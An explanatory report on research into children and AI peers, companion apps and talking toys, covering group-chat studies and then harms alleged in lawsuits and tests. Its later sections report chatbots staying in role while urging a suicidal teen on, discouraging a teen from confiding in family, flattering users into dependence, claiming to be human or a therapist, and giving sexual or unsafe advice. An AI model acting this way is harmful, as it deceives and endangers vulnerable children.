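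Whether a child gains from asking a chatbot also depends on who else the child can ask. In the Gallup survey, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no strong friendships, in person or online. They may have the most to gain from a chatbot, but they also have fewer people who would notice if its answers were harmful.

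## What changes when an AI joins a group of children

Almost all the studies described so far paired one child with one machine. An AI character in a classroom or a group chat can also affect how the children treat each other. Suppose Mina takes her plush fox to a friend's house, where Omar and Lena are building a marble run. Mina and Lena disagree about whose ramp is better, so Mina asks the fox, and it picks Mina's.

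When two people talk, they need hardly any rules about turns, because whoever isn't speaking goes next. With three children at the table, each reply from the fox fills a pause when Omar might have spoken. The fox's verdict also raises Mina's status and gives her an ally. Several characters that agreed with her would add more pressure, as the three robots did in the eye-test experiment. Since the fox has only Mina's name, it may leave the other two out of the conversation. The children are also now an audience for each other. Mina might insult the fox to make Omar laugh, and she probably won't tell it in front of him what she tells it at bedtime.

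Three children form three pairs. Adding the fox makes six pairs, half of which include a machine. At the mathematics camp, some groups consisted of two children and the two AI teammates, Alice and Bob, so only one of the six pairs was a pair of children.

### How software picks the next speaker

People usually use the structure of a sentence and the speaker's gaze to sense when the speaker is about to finish. According to *Everything Counts* (2025), the most widely used voice agents instead rely on simple rules based on silence, such as waiting for a pause. These rules work poorly with children because a silent child may be thinking, building or sulking, and a lively group may never fall silent.

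Speech recognition often fails with young children, and it works even less well when several of them answer at once. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes a humanoid robot called Pepper that joined musical activities with groups of about six to ten children aged 3 to 6 at a daycare center in Lübeck, Germany. To get around the speech recognition problem, the researchers put "yes" and "no" buttons on the robot's tablet. This gave the robot one clear answer, though perhaps only from whichever child reached the tablet first.

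Another approach is to use a language model to determine who is talking to whom. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes Phoenix, an AI peer that joins a group through a laptop's loudspeaker. A gatekeeper model uses the eight most recent turns to determine whether the last speaker was addressing Phoenix. If not, Phoenix stays silent.

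The researchers tried Phoenix with 33 teachers before introducing it to students. The teachers tended to treat it as a tool when it had a British accent, and as a member of the group when it had an Indian or African American one. An AI's voice may therefore affect its status in a group. But a different researcher supervised the groups for each accent, and the teachers' survey ratings of Phoenix did not differ significantly between accents.

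When there are several AI characters, the software also has to choose which of them reply. *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated group chat in which one child joins two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, and an AI mentor called Lilo. After each message from the child, a language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and picks one or more characters to reply. It also sets how stubborn they should be and decides whether the mentor should step in. If several characters reply, the program writes their messages one after another, so that each takes account of the previous one. If the child writes nothing for 60 seconds, the characters start talking to each other.

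The camp's program gave Alice or Bob the turn when a child had stayed silent for too long. *Peers4U* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also takes account of what the child is doing. It gives one child four virtual classmates, who stay quiet while the child is recording speech, working on a solution or replaying someone else's. Once the child has been idle for a while, one of the classmates raises a new topic or follows up on the last one. This is better than timing silence alone, but the program still can't distinguish a bored child from one who is working something out without touching the screen.

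### AI teammates among children

Two of these research teams put a language model into a conversation with several children at once. At the camp, 22 of the 24 students, who were entering grades 6 to 8, rated their group work with and without Alice and Bob. On a scale from 0 to 20, they felt less time pressure with the AI teammates (5.67 versus 9.62) but reported more physical effort (8.48 versus 4.90), which Lyu and colleagues attribute to typing, navigating and reading the characters' messages. The students also felt less socially drawn to their group (5.21 versus 6.50 on a separate questionnaire) and thought the group coordinated less well (4.76 versus 5.54).

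The result for time pressure is the strongest (p = 0.002). The two results about the group are weaker (p = 0.029 and 0.047). The students filled in at least eight scales, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. The groups with AI also had fewer children (two or three instead of three or four), shared one computer, and always worked after the human-only groups had finished. Crowding around a keyboard could make a group less sociable even without AI. It is also unclear whether students who gave the group a low rating were thinking of the other children or of Alice and Bob.

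In interviews, the students judged the characters by the manners they expected of classmates. They called a character "rude" or "mean" when it repeated a suggestion without acknowledging what they had said. They found it distracting when Alice and Bob proposed different methods without explaining why. They also did not welcome having to teach Alice, the weaker of the two, and one complained, "We have to coach the AI."

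When the students designed their own deferential partner, one group's poster showed two AI peers that withdraw as soon as the student says "I get it". But in a survey with 16 usable responses, 12 students put "Only shows up when I ask for it" among the five features they liked least, and 12 put error-spotting among the five they liked most. They seem to have wanted a partner that stays nearby, speaks up about a mistake and stops when told to. Ten also disliked an AI peer that sometimes admits it isn't sure. Following that preference would push designers toward a character that sounds more certain than it should.

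In *PeerGPT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked six children aged 11 and 12, in two groups of three, to design a city for the year 2050. An agent called Blue, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5 and spoke aloud, moderated one group and played an engineer in the other. As moderator, Blue contributed 129 of the 583 segments of talk the researchers counted (22%). It kept the group to its schedule, but the children often ignored its longer instructions, and one joked about wanting a promotion and a raise from it. They also had less free discussion among themselves until they began building their model of the city. When the others pressed one boy to speak and told him to hurry up, he fell silent, and Blue did not intervene in time.

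In the other group, a child moderated and Blue supplied ideas. The child repeatedly passed its ideas on to the others and asked what they thought, so the AI's remarks led to more talk among the children. This suggests that an AI may disrupt a group less when a child is in charge. But there was only one group for each role, so the difference could also come from the children themselves.

### One child among software classmates

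Peers4U and Lilo each have only one child in the conversation, so they can show how a child behaves in something that feels like a group, but not how an AI affects a friendship between two children.

Zheng and colleagues tested Peers4U with 22 Chinese children aged 6 to 8 who were practicing subtraction. Each child first solved a problem alone, by drawing, writing, speaking or moving objects on a tablet. The program analyzed the solution and assembled the four classmates. "Leading" classmates had useful methods the child had not yet shown. "Struggling" classmates had incomplete or flawed solutions and asked for help. Half of the children met four leading classmates, and the other half met two of each kind.

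Eight of the 11 children with only leading classmates went on to create 22 extra solutions of their own, compared with three children and seven solutions in the mixed groups. But children in the mixed groups were more willing to learn with the same classmates again. This may be because the struggling classmates wrote to them privately to ask for help, and seven children said they enjoyed teaching or helping. One noticed a mistake of his own only while explaining. The camp students resented this role, but they were about five years older, and a classmate that openly asks for help may be easier to accept than a teammate that just gets things wrong.

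Having four stronger classmates did not seem to lower the children's sense of their own standing. Children in the leading groups did not rate their classmates as better at mathematics than children in the mixed groups did, and reported no more pressure. Young children may judge ability by signs other than the number of solutions, as one girl did when she took her classmates' long discussion as proof that they weren't very good. Another child did compare numbers and worried about "falling behind everyone" after making only two solutions.

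The study also shows how software can exclude a child unintentionally. For each of the 157 topics that the program raised, Zheng and colleagues generated an alternative message in which a character followed its own interests instead of the child's needs. The children never saw these alternatives, but two experienced teachers rated both versions without knowing which was which. They judged 43 of the alternatives inappropriate, compared with 13 of the originals. In 31 of the 43, the child had little role in the conversation, often because one character was mainly addressing another. A more lifelike group of characters may therefore be worse for the child, who ends up watching them talk to each other.

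Some children became upset even with the better version. One boy grew impatient as messages kept arriving, covered his ears and asked to stop. A girl was delighted when an AI classmate used the same method as she had, but it later praised a different one. She sent it an angry message, then ignored several topics in a row. She rejoined the chat only after telling her classmates that they had not supported her. She seems to have seen the character as an ally and its praise for another method as a betrayal.

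Lilo deliberately puts a child into a quarrel between two AI characters. Sagi wants only boys at his birthday party and refuses to invite his friend Reut, who is hurt. A mentor comments on the child's messages with a traffic light, where red means stop, yellow means think about the other side, and green means carry on. Elbaum and colleagues tested Lilo with 28 children aged 9 to 11, who chatted in Hebrew in an app that resembled WhatsApp. An experimenter told the children beforehand that both characters were AI and asked them to imagine that the two were their friends.

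Even so, most of the children in the 17 interviews the team analyzed said that Sagi and Reut sounded like real children. Some pointed to the arguing, and others to the way the characters wrote. A few disagreed. One girl noticed that neither character remarked on her use of the word "empathetic", which real children would have found oddly grown-up. Another child said the two were too stubborn, because real friends usually come around.

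In the 26 sessions with complete records, the children wrote 261 of the 936 messages, Sagi 270, Reut 224 and the mentor 181. The children's share was 28%, slightly above an equal share of 25%, so the characters did not crowd them out. But the software largely determined this share, because a child could not send several messages in a row before a character replied. The characters sent an average of 2.6 messages for each message from a child. A real class chat would be far busier, as one girl pointed out when she compared the chat with her own group of 24 children.

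The children also rated their self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they could cope, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings rose from 4.85 to 5.77 for coping with unpleasant messages aimed at them, and from 4.58 to 5.38 for responding when another child was the target. They did not find such messages reliably easier to recognize, and the strategies they said they would use hardly changed.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from Lilo. An experimenter read the self-efficacy questions aloud both times, and after an hour of talking about quarrels, some children may have wanted to give an encouraging answer. The program also made success likely. After two or three considerate messages in a row, the orchestrator made the characters less stubborn, whereas a real friend might stay stubborn. The orchestrator also intercepted insults before they reached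 Sagi or Reut, so no child saw how a friend reacts to one. The children liked this safety, and several said that an AI would not judge them or hold a bad message against them later. The safety may make it easier to start practicing, but it removes the part of a real quarrel that a child most needs to learn to handle.

### Robots in nurseries, schools and a shopping mall

Some earlier trials with robots lasted much longer. In 2007, Fumihide Tanaka, Aaron Cicourel and Javier Movellan reported on a small humanoid robot that spent 45 sessions over five months in a classroom of American toddlers. The toddlers' interaction with the robot improved over the first 27 sessions, worsened over the next 15, when the researchers limited it to a few predictable behaviors, and recovered in the last three, when they restored the full range. By the end, the toddlers treated the robot more like a peer than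 a toy. Trials like this are unusual. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* covers 29 studies with children under 3, most of them laboratory experiments.

In an 18-day trial that Takayuki Kanda and colleagues published in 2004, two English-speaking robots stood near first- and sixth-grade classrooms in a Japanese school. Children visited them often in the first week, usually with friends, but lost interest and visited much less in the second.

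Those robots could say only about 300 sentences. A language model can keep producing new ones, so its novelty may last longer, though its personality could still become predictable. The studies of Alice and Bob, Blue, Peers4U and Lilo can't settle this, because no child in them used the AI characters on more than two days. Their results may be comparable to those from the first week in the Japanese school.

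Children in groups can also be cruel to a robot. In *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, Darling recounts how children in a Japanese shopping mall insulted a robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had treated it worst. Most had been curious about how it would react or had enjoyed mistreating it, and about half had mistreated it even though they believed it could perceive what they were doing. *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?* also cites reports of children bullying an educational robot.

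Engineers first tried to solve the problem by having the robot leave. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Dražen Brščić and colleagues enabled a robot to predict when abuse was likely and move away beforehand, toward taller people who were probably adults. In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) had a robot express three kinds of anger instead. Only "furious anger" made people obstruct it less often. Mild annoyance may have been the reaction curious children were hoping for.

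Children can't physically attack an AI character in a group chat, but they can insult it in front of their friends, and a language model will respond differently each time. The mall studies suggest that some children would find this entertaining. They don't show whether a group that enjoys tormenting a machine becomes crueler to classmates. Finding out would require observing the same children with each other afterwards.

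### Quiet children, speaking time and contact between children

Teachers might hope that an AI member would draw quiet children into a discussion. Peers4U provides the most detailed measurements of participation: some children sent no messages and one sent 79. Whether a child answered a question depended heavily on whom it addressed.

| Whom the question addressed | Questions the child answered |
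|---|---|
| Another virtual classmate, in the group chat | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Everyone, in the group chat | 80 of 277 (29%) |
| The child, in the group chat | 42 of 61 (69%) |
| The child, in a private chat | 65 of 85 (76%) |

When a topic in the group chat got no reply, a classmate could follow up twice, usually with a simpler question and sometimes with one aimed at the child. Children replied to 29% of the 106 topics before any follow-up, 47% after the first and 69% after the second, counting earlier replies. Part of this increase may come from asking again rather than from changing the question, but no comparison group heard the original question repeated, so the two effects can't be separated. A reply also doesn't always mean that a child feels included. One boy sighed, looked tense and answered only when a classmate prompted him, and he relaxed only after the lesson ended.

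Research on other groups also favors private invitations. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites evidence that people respond better to an agent's private prompts than to its public ones, and that a very prominent agent can make people feel less needed in a discussion. But a child who answers a virtual classmate in private has still not spoken in front of the other children. None of these studies measured whether a quiet child spoke more to other children after an AI joined. *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?* notes that researchers have rarely studied how shyness affects children's interactions with robots.

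It is also unclear whether an AI takes speaking time away from children. Blue's 22% of the talk was slightly less than an equal share for one of four members, but we don't know how much the three boys would have said without it. For a comparison, we have to turn to *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), which did not focus on children. Learners solved a problem in groups with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. They sent a median of 12, 11 and 10 messages respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a scale where 1 means that everyone contributes equally, the groups scored between 0.87 and 0.89 in all three conditions. The AI teammates therefore did not silence people, but these groups were already so balanced that the AI had little chance to help anyone who was being left out.

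An AI's design may affect whether it replaces contact between people. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI participants joined online discussions. Without AI, 63% of the people who posted received no reply. This fell to 27% with a generic AI and 21% with an AI that had personas. People replied to each other about as often when the AI had personas (0.50 replies per person) as when there was no AI (0.48), but less often when it was generic (0.35), a drop that a count of all replies would not show.

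An AI's constant presence may also change what people talk about. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs held discussions with a voice agent. When the agent was not involved from the start, the pairs could chat casually on their own. When it was "at the table" throughout and they had no button to quiet it, they had to ask it to wait its turn. They also checked their ideas with it even when they already agreed with each other. Children often become friends through casual talk during a task, so an AI that kept them on topic could improve their work but give them less chance to form friendships.

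The evidence from children is mixed, as the camp and Blue's two groups show, but a machine can sometimes help children deal with each other. Elbaum and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a small robot called Keepon intervened in real conflicts between young children and prompted them to resolve the conflicts more constructively. The children still had to settle the conflict with each other, which a child chatting with Sagi and Reut does not have to do.

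## What has gone wrong with companion apps, AI toys and game characters

In most of the language-model studies described so far, adults controlled what the software could say. A researcher read Fluffo's lines before a child heard them, and Lilo's program caught insults before they reached Sagi or Reut. Companion apps and talking toys usually have nobody doing this, and some have failed badly.

The evidence about these failures varies in strength. A regulator or court that has heard both sides can establish what happened, and a company's admission is nearly as strong. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, often with quotations from real chats that the plaintiff's lawyers selected. Testers who pose as children can show that a product can give a harmful reply, but not that any child has received one. The deaths described below have led to settlements and ongoing lawsuits, but no court has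 found that a chatbot caused any of them.

### Staying in character during a crisis

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked with characters on Character.AI, including one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired both founders. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on the character. Her complaint quotes a last exchange in which he wrote that he could come home to the character right away, and the chatbot, still in role, urged him to do so.

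A model playing a persona tends to continue the story, and breaking off a romance to give a helpline number doesn't fit that story. A developer therefore has to add a separate rule that overrides the persona when a user seems to be in danger. Garcia alleged that Character.AI had released its product without adequate protection of this kind. On the day she sued, the company expressed sorrow over the death and said it had recently added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they write certain phrases.

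Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protects what its characters write. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the characters' output as protected speech. Judges assume at this point in a case that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

Other families sued in Texas in December 2024 and in Colorado and New York in September 2025. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in 2023, alleged that she had confided suicidal thoughts to a character taken from a video game and that it had kept the conversation going without directing her to help.

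In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it limited their daily chat time until the ban took effect in late November. The company did not admit that its characters had harmed anyone. It called the changes "extraordinary steps" that were more conservative than its competitors' policies, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

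Garcia soon reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The judge in Florida dismissed Garcia's suit and gave both sides 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Because the cases settled, no jury weighed the chats quoted in the complaints, which are on the public record, against the company's evidence.

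### Encouraging secrecy or isolation

The best-known allegation that an AI came between a child and his family concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot not presented to him as a fellow teenager. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used it for schoolwork and later wrote to it about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging wrongful death, negligence and a defective product.

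In a suit against OpenAI, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and had suggested that it knew him better than his brother did. They also alleged that OpenAI's own moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one stepped in. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint contrasts this with how OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material.

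On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards and planned improvements, in which it admitted that the safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters because a child in trouble may well talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In a court filing in November 2025, it denied responsibility for the death. It said that Raine had broken its terms of use and had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in a hundred messages and still discourage a conversation with a parent in another.

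In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with about a dozen similar suits so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Some of these suits concern adults. By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

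One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). If that count is right, it shows that a chatbot can stay on one dark theme with a child for a long time, but it doesn't show how the theme affected him.

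States have also sued OpenAI. Eight attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated complaints on October 14, 2026, and Florida had filed one in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. The states also allege that, to make people dependent, OpenAI used the chatbot's imitation of human emotion and its sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their own good.

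Companion apps had already faced similar allegations. In the Texas suit against Character.AI, a mother alleged that her autistic 17-year-old son complained to a character about limits on his screen time. It answered with sympathy for children who kill their parents, according to a screenshot in the complaint. The company declined to comment on the suit but said it was building a separate model for teenagers.

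In 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults spend 50 hours talking with 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. Some characters told the supposed child to hide a romantic relationship from their parents. Character.AI said it couldn't comment on the test design because the groups had not consulted it before publishing.

### Sexual and romantic talk

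In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which set guidelines for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

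Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. The document shows what Meta's reviewers were prepared to tolerate, but not how often its chatbots produced such responses.

A few months earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had opened accounts that identified their users as minors and got Meta's chatbots, including some with celebrities' voices, to take part in sexual role-play. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its AI products gave to users under 18 over 30 days. That is one response in 5,000, but these responses were almost certainly not spread evenly. Most teenagers probably saw none, and a few who steered the conversation that way probably saw many. In January 2026 Meta announced that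 it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

Most of the evidence on AI toys comes from testers. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of several AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma used GPT-4o, the model that produced Alice's and Bob's lines at the mathematics camp. When the adult testers brought up a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in graphic detail and introduced others they had not mentioned. Its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones, and OpenAI had admitted a similar weakness in ChatGPT.

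FoloToy suspended sales and promised a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for policy violations. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. A 4-year-old is unlikely to raise the topics the testers raised, so the tests probably exaggerate the risk of a child having such a conversation. But they do show that the manufacturer had put a general-purpose model into a children's toy without reliably restricting what it could talk about.

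Italy's data protection authority has made one of the few official findings against a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check and gave replies unsuitable for children. In 2025 it fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million. The authority ruled on how Luka handled data and checked ages, and did not establish that any particular child was harmed.

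Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleged that Character.AI's stored chats include some with "kids who were pulled into sexual conversations" (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The company's users wrote millions of chats, and no official has published how many fit that description.

### Unsafe advice

Kumma also told testers where to find matches, knives and pills in a home. It explained how to light a match in the tone of a kindly parent, adding that matches are for grown-ups. Miko 3, another toy in the same tests, told a tester where to find matches and plastic bags. Young children tend to trust an informative speaker, and a 4-year-old can't check whether such advice is safe.

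In December 2021, a 10-year-old American girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested a dangerous one involving a coin and an electrical outlet, which it had taken from a web page. Her mother was in the room and stopped it. Amazon confirmed the error and said it had fixed it. The error came from treating a popular web page as a reliable source. Alexa at the time looked up answers rather than composing them with a language model, but a chatbot that searches the web can make the same mistake.

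Snapchat's My AI failed similar tests soon after its release in 2023. A *Washington Post* columnist told it that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Snap called the assistant experimental and said it would start factoring in the age on a user's account.

Britain's data protection regulator warned in October 2023 that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks My AI posed to children. It closed the case the following year after Snap revised its assessment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate and lacked concrete evidence. The FTC did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge.

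### Claiming to be human

A character described as a 17-year-old boy will say yes when asked "Are you real?", unless the developer has told the model otherwise. In tests by ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, some Character.AI characters insisted to a tester posing as a child that they were human. Garcia's complaint also alleges that one character presented itself to her son as a licensed therapist. Character.AI pointed to the notice in every chat, which says that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction.

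The most thoroughly documented case involved an adult. In 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American whose mind had been impaired since a stroke, messaged a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and later died of his injuries. Reuters obtained the messages from his family, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real people.

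His case is relevant to children because the chat carried a notice that the messages came from AI, but the character contradicted it in conversation. A 9-year-old may be no better able than he was to decide which to believe.

### A character that repeats what players teach it

The best-known failure in a game involved the talking Darth Vader that Epic Games added to *Fortnite* in May 2025. Players soon got the character to repeat swear words and a slur in the actor James Earl Jones's recreated voice, and posted recordings. Epic said that this should not have happened and that it had fixed the problem within half an hour. The recordings and Epic's reply leave no real doubt that the incident happened, but they don't show how many of the players who heard the language were children.

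The players had tried to make the character misbehave, much like the children who tormented the robot in the Japanese mall. But everyone in the squad could hear the result, including any child who had not wanted to. Designers of single-user filters usually assume that only the person who provokes a reply will receive it, which is not true in a shared game.

### Exposing children's conversations

Talking toys leaked children's conversations even before language models made the toys fluent. In February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, the doll later used to try to persuade children to peek into a box. The regulator ruled that Cayla was a concealed listening device because a stranger nearby could connect to it over Bluetooth and listen or speak through it. The ruling was based on this capability and did not depend on anyone having spied on a child.

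In January 2026 *WIRED* reported a much larger exposure. Two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a website run by Bondu, which makes AI stuffed animals, and read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats, along with names, birth dates and family details. The company confirmed the fault and said that it had fixed it within hours and had found no sign that anyone except the researchers had accessed the data.

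Persistent memory makes such a leak more revealing, because the record of what a child has said is usually stored on a company's server. It may also include the voice of a friend who came over to play.

Companies can also pass these records on deliberately. On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It assured users that its privacy policy still protected their information. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy.

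The assets Character.AI offered at auction included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that in November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs, a firm created the day before. The proposed terms did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Duncan adds that a buyer would not have had to honor users' requests to delete their data.

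Forty-two attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, objected, arguing that the company had promised not to sell users' personal information and that bankruptcy did not free it from that promise. In an earlier test by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had also promised the tester that anything they shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

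The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale's effect on privacy. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog at first opposed Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. Giella reports that they withdrew their objections once the firm's backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment company.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes terms that partly meet the objections. Adult users' chats move to the new owner so that those users can keep using the service, but the accounts and data of users under 18 do not. Disney is paying $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's technology. The court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai hoped to complete them by the end of the month.

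Excluding under-18 accounts may not exclude everything children wrote. Someone who was 16 in 2023 is an adult now, and a 12-year-old who gave a false birth date at sign-up may be recorded as one. The attorneys general had asked for protection of all chats that users wrote as minors, including those of users who are now adults. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the company will delete the data it doesn't transfer. The sale includes the AI models too. Jones argues that the company may have built them partly from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should have found out before allowing their sale.

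### What the cases can tell us about groups, frequency and cause

Apart from the *Fortnite* character, all of these cases involve one person and one chatbot. In some of them, a friend who read the character's messages might have told an adult, or might have encouraged the character. Children may also be less likely to confide suicidal thoughts to an AI while classmates are in the chat. The long private exchanges in the Setzer and Raine complaints are therefore a poor guide to how an AI would behave in a class group chat, though they are a fair guide to what it might do if it also accepted private messages. Failures that come from the model or the database apply more directly to groups. A model that explains to one child how to light a match can also explain it to several, and a leaked group chat exposes everyone in it.

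Counts of known incidents don't show how common such incidents are. The number of suits against OpenAI rose from about two dozen in July 2026 to 33 in December, but that number depends on publicity, lawyers and whether parents could get into their child's account. Many harmful conversations probably go unreported because the child tells nobody. Tests have the opposite bias. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing, about one every four and a half minutes, but their testers were looking for them.

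Counts also can't show cause, because some children who use any popular product will die by suicide whether or not it affects them. Suppose the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors on Character.AI each belonged to a different teenager, and these teenagers died by suicide at roughly the American rate for ages 15 to 19, about 10 in 100,000 a year. About 210 would die in a year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, 21 more would die. That would be a terrible toll, but nobody could tell from the chats alone which deaths the app had caused. Lonely and anxious teenagers also seem more likely to seek out chatbots, so a higher death rate among users wouldn't show cause either.

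The companies hold much of the information that outsiders lack. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven of them, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and monitor for it afterwards. Character.AI may have created a useful comparison in November 2025, when its ban took open-ended chat away from 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. Researchers could compare how the two groups' sleep, loneliness and distress changed over the following months. Deaths are so rare that a comparison of this size could detect only a very large effect on them.

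## What telling children "this is an AI" does

The notice in every Character.AI chat was an identity disclosure, which tells the user that the speaker is an AI. A capacity disclosure tells the user what the AI lacks or cannot do, such as feel sad. An operator disclosure tells the user who runs the AI, what data that company stores and what it wants the AI to achieve.

### What a child has to understand

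Mina's plush fox could make each disclosure in one sentence: "I'm an AI," "I can't feel sad, even when I say I do," and "The company that made me keeps what you tell me and wants you to keep talking to me."

The first sentence helps only if Mina knows what an AI is and realizes that the voice she is hearing is one. At 6 she may not, since the evidence that children recognize such disclaimers starts at about age 7. Even if she understands that the fox is a machine, she may still believe it has thoughts.

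Mina can use the second sentence only if she accepts that something can say "I'm sad" when nothing in it is sad. She knows about pretending, but the people she has seen pretend all have real feelings at other times. She also has to remember the disclosure the next time the fox says it missed her.

The third sentence is the hardest for Mina because she has to imagine strangers who could read her words weeks later, and to see that a friendly question can serve somebody else's purpose. She might understand every word and still not know what to do differently.

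### Three experiments in Amsterdam

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have tested some of these disclosures on children who met a robot. In the first experiment, *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times, and with half the children she explained what the robot lacked. After Nao asked for a child's favorite color, for instance, she said that robots don't have favorite things. She also turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking. The other children heard equally long remarks about things like fairy tales and soccer.

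In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot that a person controlled either secretly or openly. Separately, the robot described itself to half of the children. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a robot told some of 276 children aged 8 to 10 that it was a machine without human psychological capacities.

The table gives the 2020 effects in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages. The abstracts of the two later papers report the direction of each effect but not its size.

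| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers disclosed | Missing capacities, explained by an adult | The human operator; the robot's description of itself | Missing capacities and machine status, stated by the robot |
| Robot seems humanlike | Lower (2.1 and 3.0 on two scales) | Lower when children knew of the operator | Lower |
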